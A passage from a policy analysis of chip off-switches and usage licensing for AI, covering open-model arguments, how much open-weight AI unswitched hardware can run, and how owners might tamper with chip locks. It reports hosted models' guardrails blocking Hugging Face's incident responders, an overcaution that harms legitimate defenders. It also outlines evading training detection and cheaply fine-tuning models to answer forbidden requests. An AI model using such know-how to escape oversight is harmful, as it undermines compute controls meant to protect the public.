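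| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Its own security breach | None |
| Open letter, July 2026 | Restrictions on open models | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Open models, chip exports and testing | None, but supports chip export controls |

### Owners should control their machines

The letter's signers value open models because an organisation can keep its data to itself, adapt the model and run it wherever it needs to. Mozilla makes the same point with its slogan about owners and renters. Usage licensing would weaken this ownership even if the weights stayed free. Someone who lawfully owned a chip and lawfully downloaded a model would still need permission every week to run the model on the chip. They would need the same permission for anything else they did with the chip, because the meter counts all computation.

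EFF adds a constitutional argument. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. It now argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, especially when a government imposes them without clear and fair standards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any system that licenses them to include First Amendment protections. Neither is writing about chip licences, but a court might ask similar questions if a regulator withheld a chip licence to stop people from running a particular model. American courts generally expect a licensing system that restricts speech to have clear criteria and quick judicial review. A regulator could provide both for routine renewals, but quick review would be difficult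 during an emergency shutdown.

Supporters of licensing can reply that societies already put conditions on owning powerful machines, such as aircraft and radio transmitters. They add that the meter need not record what the chip is doing, and that a law-abiding company could automate its renewals. This is a good answer for a data centre with thousands of GPUs. It is less reassuring for an individual, because a chip without a licence does not run, whereas older licensing systems mostly punish misuse after the fact. A pilot who loses a licence, for example, can still physically start the plane.

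### Open models spread power

The letter's signers argue that if only a few companies control advanced AI, the failure of any one of them affects a large part of society, and customers have little bargaining power. In *Meet the open source 'rebel alliance'*, Surman (2026), Mozilla's president, writes about using open source to break the largest technology companies' dominance of AI. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue argues for competition over consolidation.

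The argument also has a geopolitical version. Most countries depend on models published elsewhere, and if the United States restricted its own open releases, users in these countries would probably turn to Chinese models. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and people have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

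A single authoriser for AI chips would concentrate power more than closed models do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete, so a customer who loses access to one can go to another, whereas a sole licensing body could stop a customer from running any model on licensed chips.

The best reply is Gomes's proposal to let weights circulate and put the safeguards in hardware. A chip control would also treat Chinese and American models alike, so users would have no reason to switch to a Chinese model. They would have a reason to switch to Chinese chips, but that takes more time and money than downloading a different model. The proposal is weaker if one government holds the keys, because the countries that most need open models would then depend on that government to run them.

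### Public scrutiny and defence

The letter's signers think that if more people examine a model, more will find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They also think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had supplied an example shortly before the letter appeared. When its security team asked hosted frontier models to help analyse the July break-in, the models' guardrails blocked the work. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's advice that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

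The defender in this case needed a model that its supplier couldn't restrict, but that doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because an attacker can also run GLM 5.2 without restrictions. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests that a victim could give the model's provider verifiable evidence that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. The provider could then grant a narrow exception to its restrictions. This would be useful during an attack only if providers approved such requests within minutes.

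Usage licensing would not have stopped Hugging Face from running GLM 5.2, because a licensed chip can run any model. But if a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency to halt a dangerous model, defenders would lose the use of their own models too, unless the regulator had decided in advance whose chips to keep running.

### Licensing would favour large firms

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Chip licences could also favour large companies, because some compliance costs do not depend on the number of chips. If an owner had to spend $100,000 a year on records, inspections and staff, that would be about 40% of the purchase price of one eight-GPU server, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for each H100 in a server. For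 a company with 10,000 GPUs, it would be about 0.03% of their purchase price. A start-up would find it cheaper to rent computing power from a large cloud company, and would then depend on that company.

Supporters would use thresholds to limit the burden on small owners. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored sites, and Amodei wants less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, to be exempt from testing. A regulator could also issue routine licences automatically. Together, these measures would remove most of the burden. But an exemption for small clusters would also cover someone running a forbidden model on one server, and automatic licences would help only if the regulator could quickly stop issuing them to suspicious owners.

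### What a consumer exemption gives up

Many supporters would leave out consumer hardware. CSIS reports that backers of the Chip Security Act say it was always limited to data-centre GPUs. That was not obvious from the 2025 bill, which referred to export-control categories. PC Gamer pointed out that those categories included the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Huizenga's June 2026 version clearly excludes such cards.

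A similar exemption for usage licensing would answer much of the opposition. Private users would keep full control of their computers, hobbyists and small developers would avoid the paperwork, and a failure of the licensing service would not disable gaming PCs.

But people also run open models on this hardware. Masnick notes that users can run the smaller Chinese models on their own computers, though the larger ones usually need a cloud service. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so two of them can hold the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits. That copy would keep running even if the regulator withheld every licence. The exemption would also encourage people who wanted to avoid licensing to buy gaming cards, and chipmakers to sell more powerful ones. If the regulator responded by licensing the fastest gaming cards, millions of people who had bought a card to play games would have the same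 ownership objection.

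## How much open-weight AI could run on chips without an off-switch

A licensing rule would not initially cover any AI chip now in use. How much this matters depends on how many of those chips an open model needs, which depends mainly on memory.

### The memory a model needs

The largest open models have about a trillion weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot published one that size, Kimi K2, in July 2025, and the French company Mistral published another, Mistral Large 4, in late October 2026. At 4 bits per weight, each takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

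| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 120 billion | 60 GB | Desktop with an AMD processor and 128 GB of shared memory |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 338 GB | Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of shared memory |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight 80 GB GPUs |

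Real files are somewhat larger, because a 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. In Nvidia's format the average is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Mistral Large 4 would be about 560 gigabytes and still fit on the server. Older servers can work too. LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512 NVFP4)* lists the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3 as suitable for a server of H100s or A100s, and Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020.

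The machine also needs working memory. As a model reads and writes, it stores some numbers for each token to avoid recomputing them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this takes 2 × 80 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a session of 27,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte H100 holding the model at 4 bits per parameter has 45 gigabytes left, enough for about five such sessions. Newer models compress the stored numbers, but they still limit how many users one machine can serve at once.

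Speed matters too, because a chip has to read weights from memory for every token it generates. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into groups, and only a few groups are used for each token. It uses 49 billion weights per token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At 4 bits per weight, the server reads about 25 gigabytes per token, instead of the 500 it would read if the model used every weight.

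This design suits consumer machines that have a lot of memory but read it slowly. The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio reads about 819 gigabytes a second. Mistral Large 3 uses only 41 billion weights per token, so the Mac can write at most about 40 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, but still good enough for one person. If the Mac had to read the whole model for each token, the limit would be 2.4, too slow for most purposes.

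Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves almost no room for further quantisation. Better models on small machines will therefore have to come mostly from getting more ability out of the same number of weights.

### How far gaming cards trail the frontier

Developers have so far been good at making small models capable. Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card, an RTX 5090 then costing under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. A 30-billion-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model answered 71% correctly and o1 answered 75%.

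Those data end in August 2025. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag is shorter when open models of any size are included. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the clearest recent measurements. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI had tested before. In October,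 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

The lag between open-weight and closed models still matters. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

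These tests provide little evidence about gaming cards, because GLM-5.2 is too big to run on one. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that an RTX 5090 would run a model of GLM-5.2's ability in roughly 18 months, which means the end of 2027 at the earliest. GLM-5.2 is as good at hacking as closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, so the gaming card would be about two years behind the frontier of that time. Osman founded a company in this business and has every reason to be optimistic, yet even this forecast implies a longer lag than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months. This suggests that benchmarks do overstate small models' ability, at least at hacking.

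If consumer hardware were exempt, people could therefore still run models perhaps one or two years behind the frontier. Old servers, and a few very expensive desktops, could run models about half a year behind.

### How many chips already exist

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, roughly half of them Nvidia's. Because these chips vary greatly in computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the number of chips only by coincidence.

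Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a government could give those five companies orders even if their chips had no switch. The other 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 700,000 eight-GPU servers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

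China's share includes smuggled chips, which are the hardest for an American regulator to reach. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI also found a gap in trade records that is consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

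Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so its totals leave out gaming cards, Macs and AMD desktops. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year, but most have too little memory for a 30-billion-weight model. But if just a million people owned a 24-gigabyte card, they could run a million copies of such a model.

### A shrinking share, but not a shrinking amount

New chips with off-switches would not remove any of these machines. CNAS estimates that chips that companies started designing in January 2027 would first ship between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. Until then, companies would keep selling chips without a switch. Total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI. If it only doubled each year from the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, it would still exceed 110 million by mid-2028 and reach 640 million by the start of 2031. Shortages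 of electricity or memory could slow this growth, and a firmware update might put a weaker switch on some of the chips. But each year of delay could easily double the total computing power of the chips sold before the new design is ready.

Chips also stay useful for years. Among leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. After that the chip can still run models, and its owner may sell it cheaply to someone who couldn't have afforded it new. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

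Supporters of off-switches can point out that rapid growth in computing power also shrinks the share held by chips without them. Suppose the world has 10 units of computing power when the first chips with switches ship, all later chips have switches, and the total doubles every year. After three years the total is 80 units, and chips without switches make up 12.5% of it. If the total instead grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent growth, their share would fall to about 6%. If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share after *t* years is 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

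But the 10 units still exist. If a tenth of them went out of use each year, about 7 would be left after three years, and someone with a downloaded model could still run it on them.

The share of computing power without an off-switch matters for anything that depends on keeping up with others. A developer with a small part of the world's computing power cannot train the best models. Defenders with the other 87.5% could also run far more copies of a model, or a better model, to find and fix software flaws. An off-switch could therefore gradually become effective against a secret project to overtake the leading laboratories.

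Whether someone can run a released model depends on the number of chips they have, not their share of the world's supply. A criminal group that needs eight GPUs can run the model whether those eight are a thousandth or a millionth of the total. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon would be as dangerous in 2031 as in 2028, unless defences had improved.

The same hardware can also do more work as software improves. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from newer chips, but part comes from smaller models with the same ability and better programs for running them, which also work on old chips. The 10 units could therefore run more copies at a given level of ability each year, even as some of the chips broke.

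Developers could also keep using chips without an off-switch to train new open models at least as good as Mistral Large 4, though these would fall behind the frontier over the years. Mistral trained that model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Franzen. Those GPUs have about as much 8-bit computing power as 10,000 H100s, a small fraction of what smugglers have probably taken into China.

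### Chinese chips

An American licensing rule would not cover the chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Huawei, the main producer, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 with its Ascend line, by Epoch AI's count, but a smaller share of the computing power because each chip is weaker. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei's share of the total for the five companies compared there was about 3%.

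Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's total computing power output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would still reach only about 11%.

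The share is reassuring, but the absolute amount is much less so. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but the Huawei site could hold thousands of copies of a trillion-weight model.

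Open models already run on these chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* recounts that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend platform before releasing a preview in April 2026. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, which could mean the expensive main stage or only the cheaper adjustments after it. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese-made chips run popular models and are beginning to train them.

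For now, most of these chips stay in China. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Someone in Europe or Brazil who wanted to avoid licensed American chips could more easily buy a used H100 or a gaming card than an Ascend server. This would change if Huawei had chips to spare for export, since buyers who disliked the American licences would want them.

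Timing is also a problem. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and that developing and spreading the controls could take about as long as that dominance lasts. If Epoch AI is right about memory, the dominance should last at least until 2028. But under CNAS's slower estimate, the first chips with switches would ship in 2031, a year after Huawei plans to introduce an Ascend chip that stacks circuits vertically to make up for the company's older manufacturing methods.

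### How many copies a modest stock could run

A supporter of off-switches might accept all this but answer that a few stray copies don't matter much. Running large numbers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, still requires data centres, where new chips with switches would go.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many AI agents a hardware system can serve at once. The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fix problems in public software projects. Each session has up to 200 turns, and an average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. The testers add agents until the replies become too slow, then record the largest number the hardware could serve. The first model tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model.

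Nvidia published results for a required speed of 30 tokens a second. An H200, which is an H100 with more memory, served 1.4 agents. A newer GB300 served 57.5 in a rack of 72 linked chips. Multiplying these rates by the number of chips gives a rough idea of what a stock without switches could do:

| Chips without a switch | Agents on H200s | Agents on GB300s in full racks |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | about 100 | about 4,100 |
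| 1,000 | 1,400 | about 58,000 |
| 10,000 | 14,000 | 575,000 |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 5.75 million |

The gap between the two chips is probably smaller than measured. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. But much of the gap is real. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that H200s were competitive on cost when serving a few users of the DeepSeek model, but ran short of fast memory when serving many. The results also depend on the model, and a smaller one would allow many more agents per chip.

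The supporter's answer is fairly strong for older chips. A million agents would need about 714,000 H200s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An owner with one eight-GPU server could run about 11 agents, which might be useful to a criminal but could not rival a large company's workforce.

A million agents would need only about 17,400 of the GB300 chips that Nvidia is selling now, or 242 racks. At the efficiency Nvidia reports, the chips would draw about 16 megawatts, around a tenth of the power that Huawei's Inner Mongolia site supplies to its computers. Officials could find such a site fairly easily in a country that wanted to help, but none of its chips would have an off-switch. Similar chips will be on sale for years before any replacement with a switch could ship. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents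 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because new chips are especially good at this kind of work.

The number of AI agents needed to do serious harm depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon needs one copy of a model, and a gang breaking into companies might need a dozen. Taking over a large share of AI research, or trying to overwhelm a country's defences, would probably require hundreds of thousands. An off-switch on new chips would eventually make the largest of these projects harder to carry out, but it would barely affect the smallest.

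### Running a model across scattered machines

Someone without a large enough machine can run a model across several smaller ones. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, runs them, and passes the result to the next. Mistral Large 4 would need about 25 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. This works reasonably well in one building with a fast network, and it requires no data-centre chips.

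Running the model over the internet is slower because every token has to pass through all 25 machines in turn. The machines exchange only tens of kilobytes per token, which a home connection can easily carry, but if each step takes 40 milliseconds, a token takes one second. *Petals* (Borzunov et al., 2022) reached about that speed with a 176-billion-weight model on consumer GPUs. An agent often writes a few hundred tokens at a time. At one token a second, 300 tokens take five minutes, compared with ten seconds at the 30 tokens a second in the Nvidia test.

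Such a network can work on many sessions at once, because a machine that has passed on one session's token can start on another's. Even slow agents could do harm over weeks. But the volunteers would have to find and trust one another, and a machine that disconnected would interrupt every session using it. Running a smaller model on one card is usually simpler, particularly as small models improve.

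Training across scattered machines is harder because the machines also have to combine their changes to the weights. In ordinary training, they share a correction for every weight after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, the corrections take up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take 27 minutes per step, and a frontier training run has many thousands of steps.

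Researchers have found two ways to reduce this burden. One is to let each machine train alone for many steps before it shares its changes. The American company Prime Intellect did this in late 2024, training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with servers on three continents. The other is to divide the model's layers among machines, as Petals does. Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) showed that the machines then spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic for each token but only doubles the data that each machine passes on.

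By the 6 × N × D rule, Prime Intellect's run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, around a seventieth of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. It used servers with H100s, so it is better evidence for training across several small data centres than across gaming PCs. A million high-end gaming cards have more nominal computing power than 100,000 H100s, but nobody has organised AI training on anything like that scale. Splitting a run between cloud companies may be a more practical way to avoid notice, and Ansari reports that software for spotting AI training becomes less accurate when developers do this.

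Adapting a released model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. *MegaTrain* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes training models with more than 100 billion weights on a single GPU. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed would need about 570 years to train a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. But it would need only a little over three hours to train an existing model on another 10 million tokens, which can be enough to change how the model responds to forbidden requests.

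## Whether an off-switch can withstand tampering by the chip's owner

An off-switch works only if the chip's owner cannot disable it. Preventing that is harder than ordinary computer security, where a defender such as a bank owns the servers, keeps them in a locked room, watches for intruders and installs security updates promptly. The person trying to break an off-switch may be the one holding the chip, who can work in private for months, practise on spare chips and refuse every update.

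Rohlf (2024), a critic of the RAND and CNAS proposals, compares them to digital rights management, the locks that film and games companies use to stop customers copying what they have bought. In both cases the customer has to hold the locked product to use it. Rohlf expects opponents to spend far more money on defeating a chip lock than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones.

The risk of tampering depends on who owns the chip. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid paying for licences to look mostly for mistakes in firmware and licence checks, which known techniques can largely prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. Government laboratories can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical even for them.

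### What a firmware licence can withstand

Firmware licensing could reach chips already in use, but it offers the weakest protection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, concedes that it is open to physical attack unless the hardware changes too. However, Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though they think security cameras could partly compensate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours periodic licences, accepts that firmware measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

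Nvidia built the H100's security features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

A mistake in the firmware could also last for years, despite rollback protection. Even if the manufacturer releases a repaired version, an owner who never installs it can keep exploiting the flaw. The regulator could refuse to license chips that had not been updated, but an owner who has bypassed the licence check no longer needs licences.

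### Why thousands of blocks might reverse the odds

The later design has thousands of security blocks, and Petrie argues that an attacker has to defeat block after block. In Petrie's view, this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack because the attacker needs only one to succeed.

If an attacker must defeat all *n* blocks to unlock a chip, and each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of unlocking the chip is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An attacker who defeats each block 99.9% of the time would unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks only about 0.005% of the time. If every failure ruined the chip, the attacker would use up about 22,000 chips for each one unlocked.

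The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Success rate against each block | Chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks | Chance with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

Petrie's paper mentions "thousands" of blocks but uses 1,000 in one calculation and 10,000 in another. Against an attacker with a 99.9% success rate, the lock would be weak with 1,000 blocks but very strong with 10,000.

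The paper is also inconsistent about whether an attacker must defeat "every single" block or only "the majority". An attacker with a 99.9% chance of defeating each block would leave an average of 10 out of 10,000 locked. If the chip could still do useful work with up to 10 locked blocks, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 0.005% to about 58%. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, so designers would have to put the blocks in parts that the chip cannot work without. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that every path through the chip depends on several blocks.

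The calculation also assumes the attacker gets only one attempt at each block. If a failed attempt did not damage the chip, the attacker could try again. Petrie therefore proposes putting the security circuits right next to the essential ones, so that a failed attempt would probably break the chip.

Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attack. But even with four times as many transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use only 2% of an H100's transistors. The extra engineering work would be a bigger drawback than the extra space.

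### Failures that all the blocks would share

The weakest assumption in Petrie's argument is that the blocks are independent. If they are copies of one design, someone who finds a flaw in it can use it against all 10,000 blocks and every other chip of the same model. Rohlf argues that a chip lock is worth having only if the effort needed to defeat it rises with the number of chips. With a shared flaw, defeating the lock on the first chip might take a year of expert work, and the next 10,000 chips might take almost none.

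Even a 1% chance that the blocks share a flaw and that someone finds it would be about 200 times the 0.005% chance, calculated above, of defeating the blocks separately. The flaw would also unlock every chip of that model, not just one in 22,000. The switch's strength therefore depends mainly on the chance of a shared flaw, which nobody knows how to calculate.

Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of block in each chip would help a good deal. If a chip had 2,500 blocks of each of four kinds and a flaw opened every block of one kind, the attacker would still face 7,500 blocks. With a 99.9% chance of defeating each one, the attacker would have about a 0.06% chance of unlocking the chip. That chance would rise to 0.7% if flaws opened two kinds and 8% if they opened three. But the same company would probably design all four kinds, and the same factory would make them, so they could still share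 a flaw.

Someone could also introduce a weakness deliberately during design or manufacture. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from governments because it would affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes checking the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways of checking that a factory has made a chip honestly. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks.

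A thief with the authoriser's signing key could forge licences that every block using that key would accept, without having to attack the blocks themselves. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. The chips in that batch would stay unlocked permanently, however, because the key is wired into their circuits.

Most other hardware flaws are just as permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check treaty compliance, notes that engineers can sometimes repair firmware but usually cannot repair circuits after manufacture. It estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator who discovered a flaw shared by that many chips might have to choose between paying that much to replace them and accepting a switch that no longer worked.

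### How earlier chip locks have fared

Nvidia has sold chips with a restriction that many buyers wanted to remove. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. In March, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on some machines. It extended the limiter to more cards that spring, but by August independent programmers had recovered much of the lost speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter in October.

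The limiter therefore slowed miners for about 15 months but did not stop them. It resembles firmware licensing in that the owners had the cards in their homes and a financial reason to unlock them, and one piece of software then worked on a whole range of cards. But the limiter had the harder task of recognising mining while leaving games alone. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler because an unlicensed chip refuses all work. The episode provides little evidence about switches built into thousands of separate circuits, which nobody has yet manufactured.

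Confidential computing is a closer comparison for any scheme that relies on a secret stored in a chip. It keeps a customer's program and data in protected areas of a processor, called trusted execution environments, to hide them even from the company running the machine. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated these protections on current Intel and AMD processors, so a remote customer could no longer be sure the machine was secure. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) had already warned that these environments were not secure against physical attack and that users had to trust the manufacturer. Ansari notes that designers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of confidential computing.

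An off-switch would have to withstand physical attacks by the chip's owner, because those are the main threat it faces. The 2025 failures weaken the case for attestation and location checks, which are only as trustworthy as the key that signs the chip's reports. They matter less for Petrie's main kind of security block, which stores no secret for an attacker to steal.

The wider record is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. But although people commonly unlocked iPhones in the early and mid-2010s, publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Apple achieved this partly by updating phones whose owners mostly wanted the updates.

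The survey also criticises how chipmakers test their products. They rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack new chips, and few offer researchers more than $100,000 for reporting even a critical hardware flaw. A smuggler would gain far more than that from a flaw that unlocked 10,000 smuggled chips, worth roughly $300 million at H100 prices. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips, which would be an inexpensive way to test those features before a law depended on them.

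### Ten thousand chips or eight

The embedded switch is meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret project outside government with about $1 billion to spend. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, which leaves $69,000 per chip for unlocking them. If unlocking costs more than that, the project can't afford to use 10,000 chips, and the switch has achieved its purpose.

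Someone who wants to run a released model may need only one eight-GPU server. At $69,000 per chip, unlocking all eight would cost $552,000, on top of about $250,000 for the GPUs. That would deter a hobbyist, but a successful criminal group or a small government could afford it.

Slow unlocking protects against training in the same way. If a team of specialists needed a week to unlock each chip, it could unlock eight in two months, but 10,000 would take 192 years. Even 100 such teams would need almost two years, and by then the chips would be old. One team could also sell six unlocked servers a year to buyers with no technical skill.

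Damaged chips are also a bigger problem in training. In a large training run the chips constantly combine their results, so a chip damaged by an attacker can spread errors to the others or halt the whole run. Someone running a finished model on one server can test the chips beforehand and discard any that give wrong answers.

This mismatch would disappear if the blocks were independent and each failure ruined a chip. At the 0.005% success rate, an attacker would spend almost $700 million on H100s to unlock one, which would protect against small users as well as large ones. A shared flaw would also remove the mismatch, but by making both small-scale and large-scale use cheap. The mismatch matters most if the attack is reliable but slow and expensive. That seems likely for a well-made switch, because no design is perfect and specialists improve with practice.

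For now, someone who needs one server would find it much easier to buy chips without a switch than to tamper with chips that have one. Tampering would become the main way around the rule only after chips without a switch had become scarce or too weak for the models people wanted to run.

### Tamper evidence, inspections and cost

Supporters of hardware controls reply that a switch can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that for companies and other groups, breaking the switch only has to cost more than obeying the rule, and would accept detectable tampering for governments. Scher and Thiergart set a higher standard for a treaty between rival states, saying that controls should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful in combination.

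CNAS proposes reaching that standard in stages. The first chips would have licences in firmware, the next would show permanent marks if anyone opened or altered them, and later ones would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. The middle stage works against an owner who wants to keep cheating secret, such as a company that still needs to buy chips or a country that has signed a treaty.

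Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If the owner of a site with 10,000 chips had tampered with 100 of them, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, assuming that tampering always left visible marks. If the owner had altered only eight, the chance would fall to about 22%. Inspections are therefore another protection that works better against large projects, although cameras in the building could help to detect smaller ones.

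Chips at sites that no inspector visits need their own protection against tampering, such as the self-disabling enclosures that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes. Similar enclosures already protect small processors that store cryptographic keys. When the report appeared in 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four of these devices with the highest rating under the main US standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The report still concludes that governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

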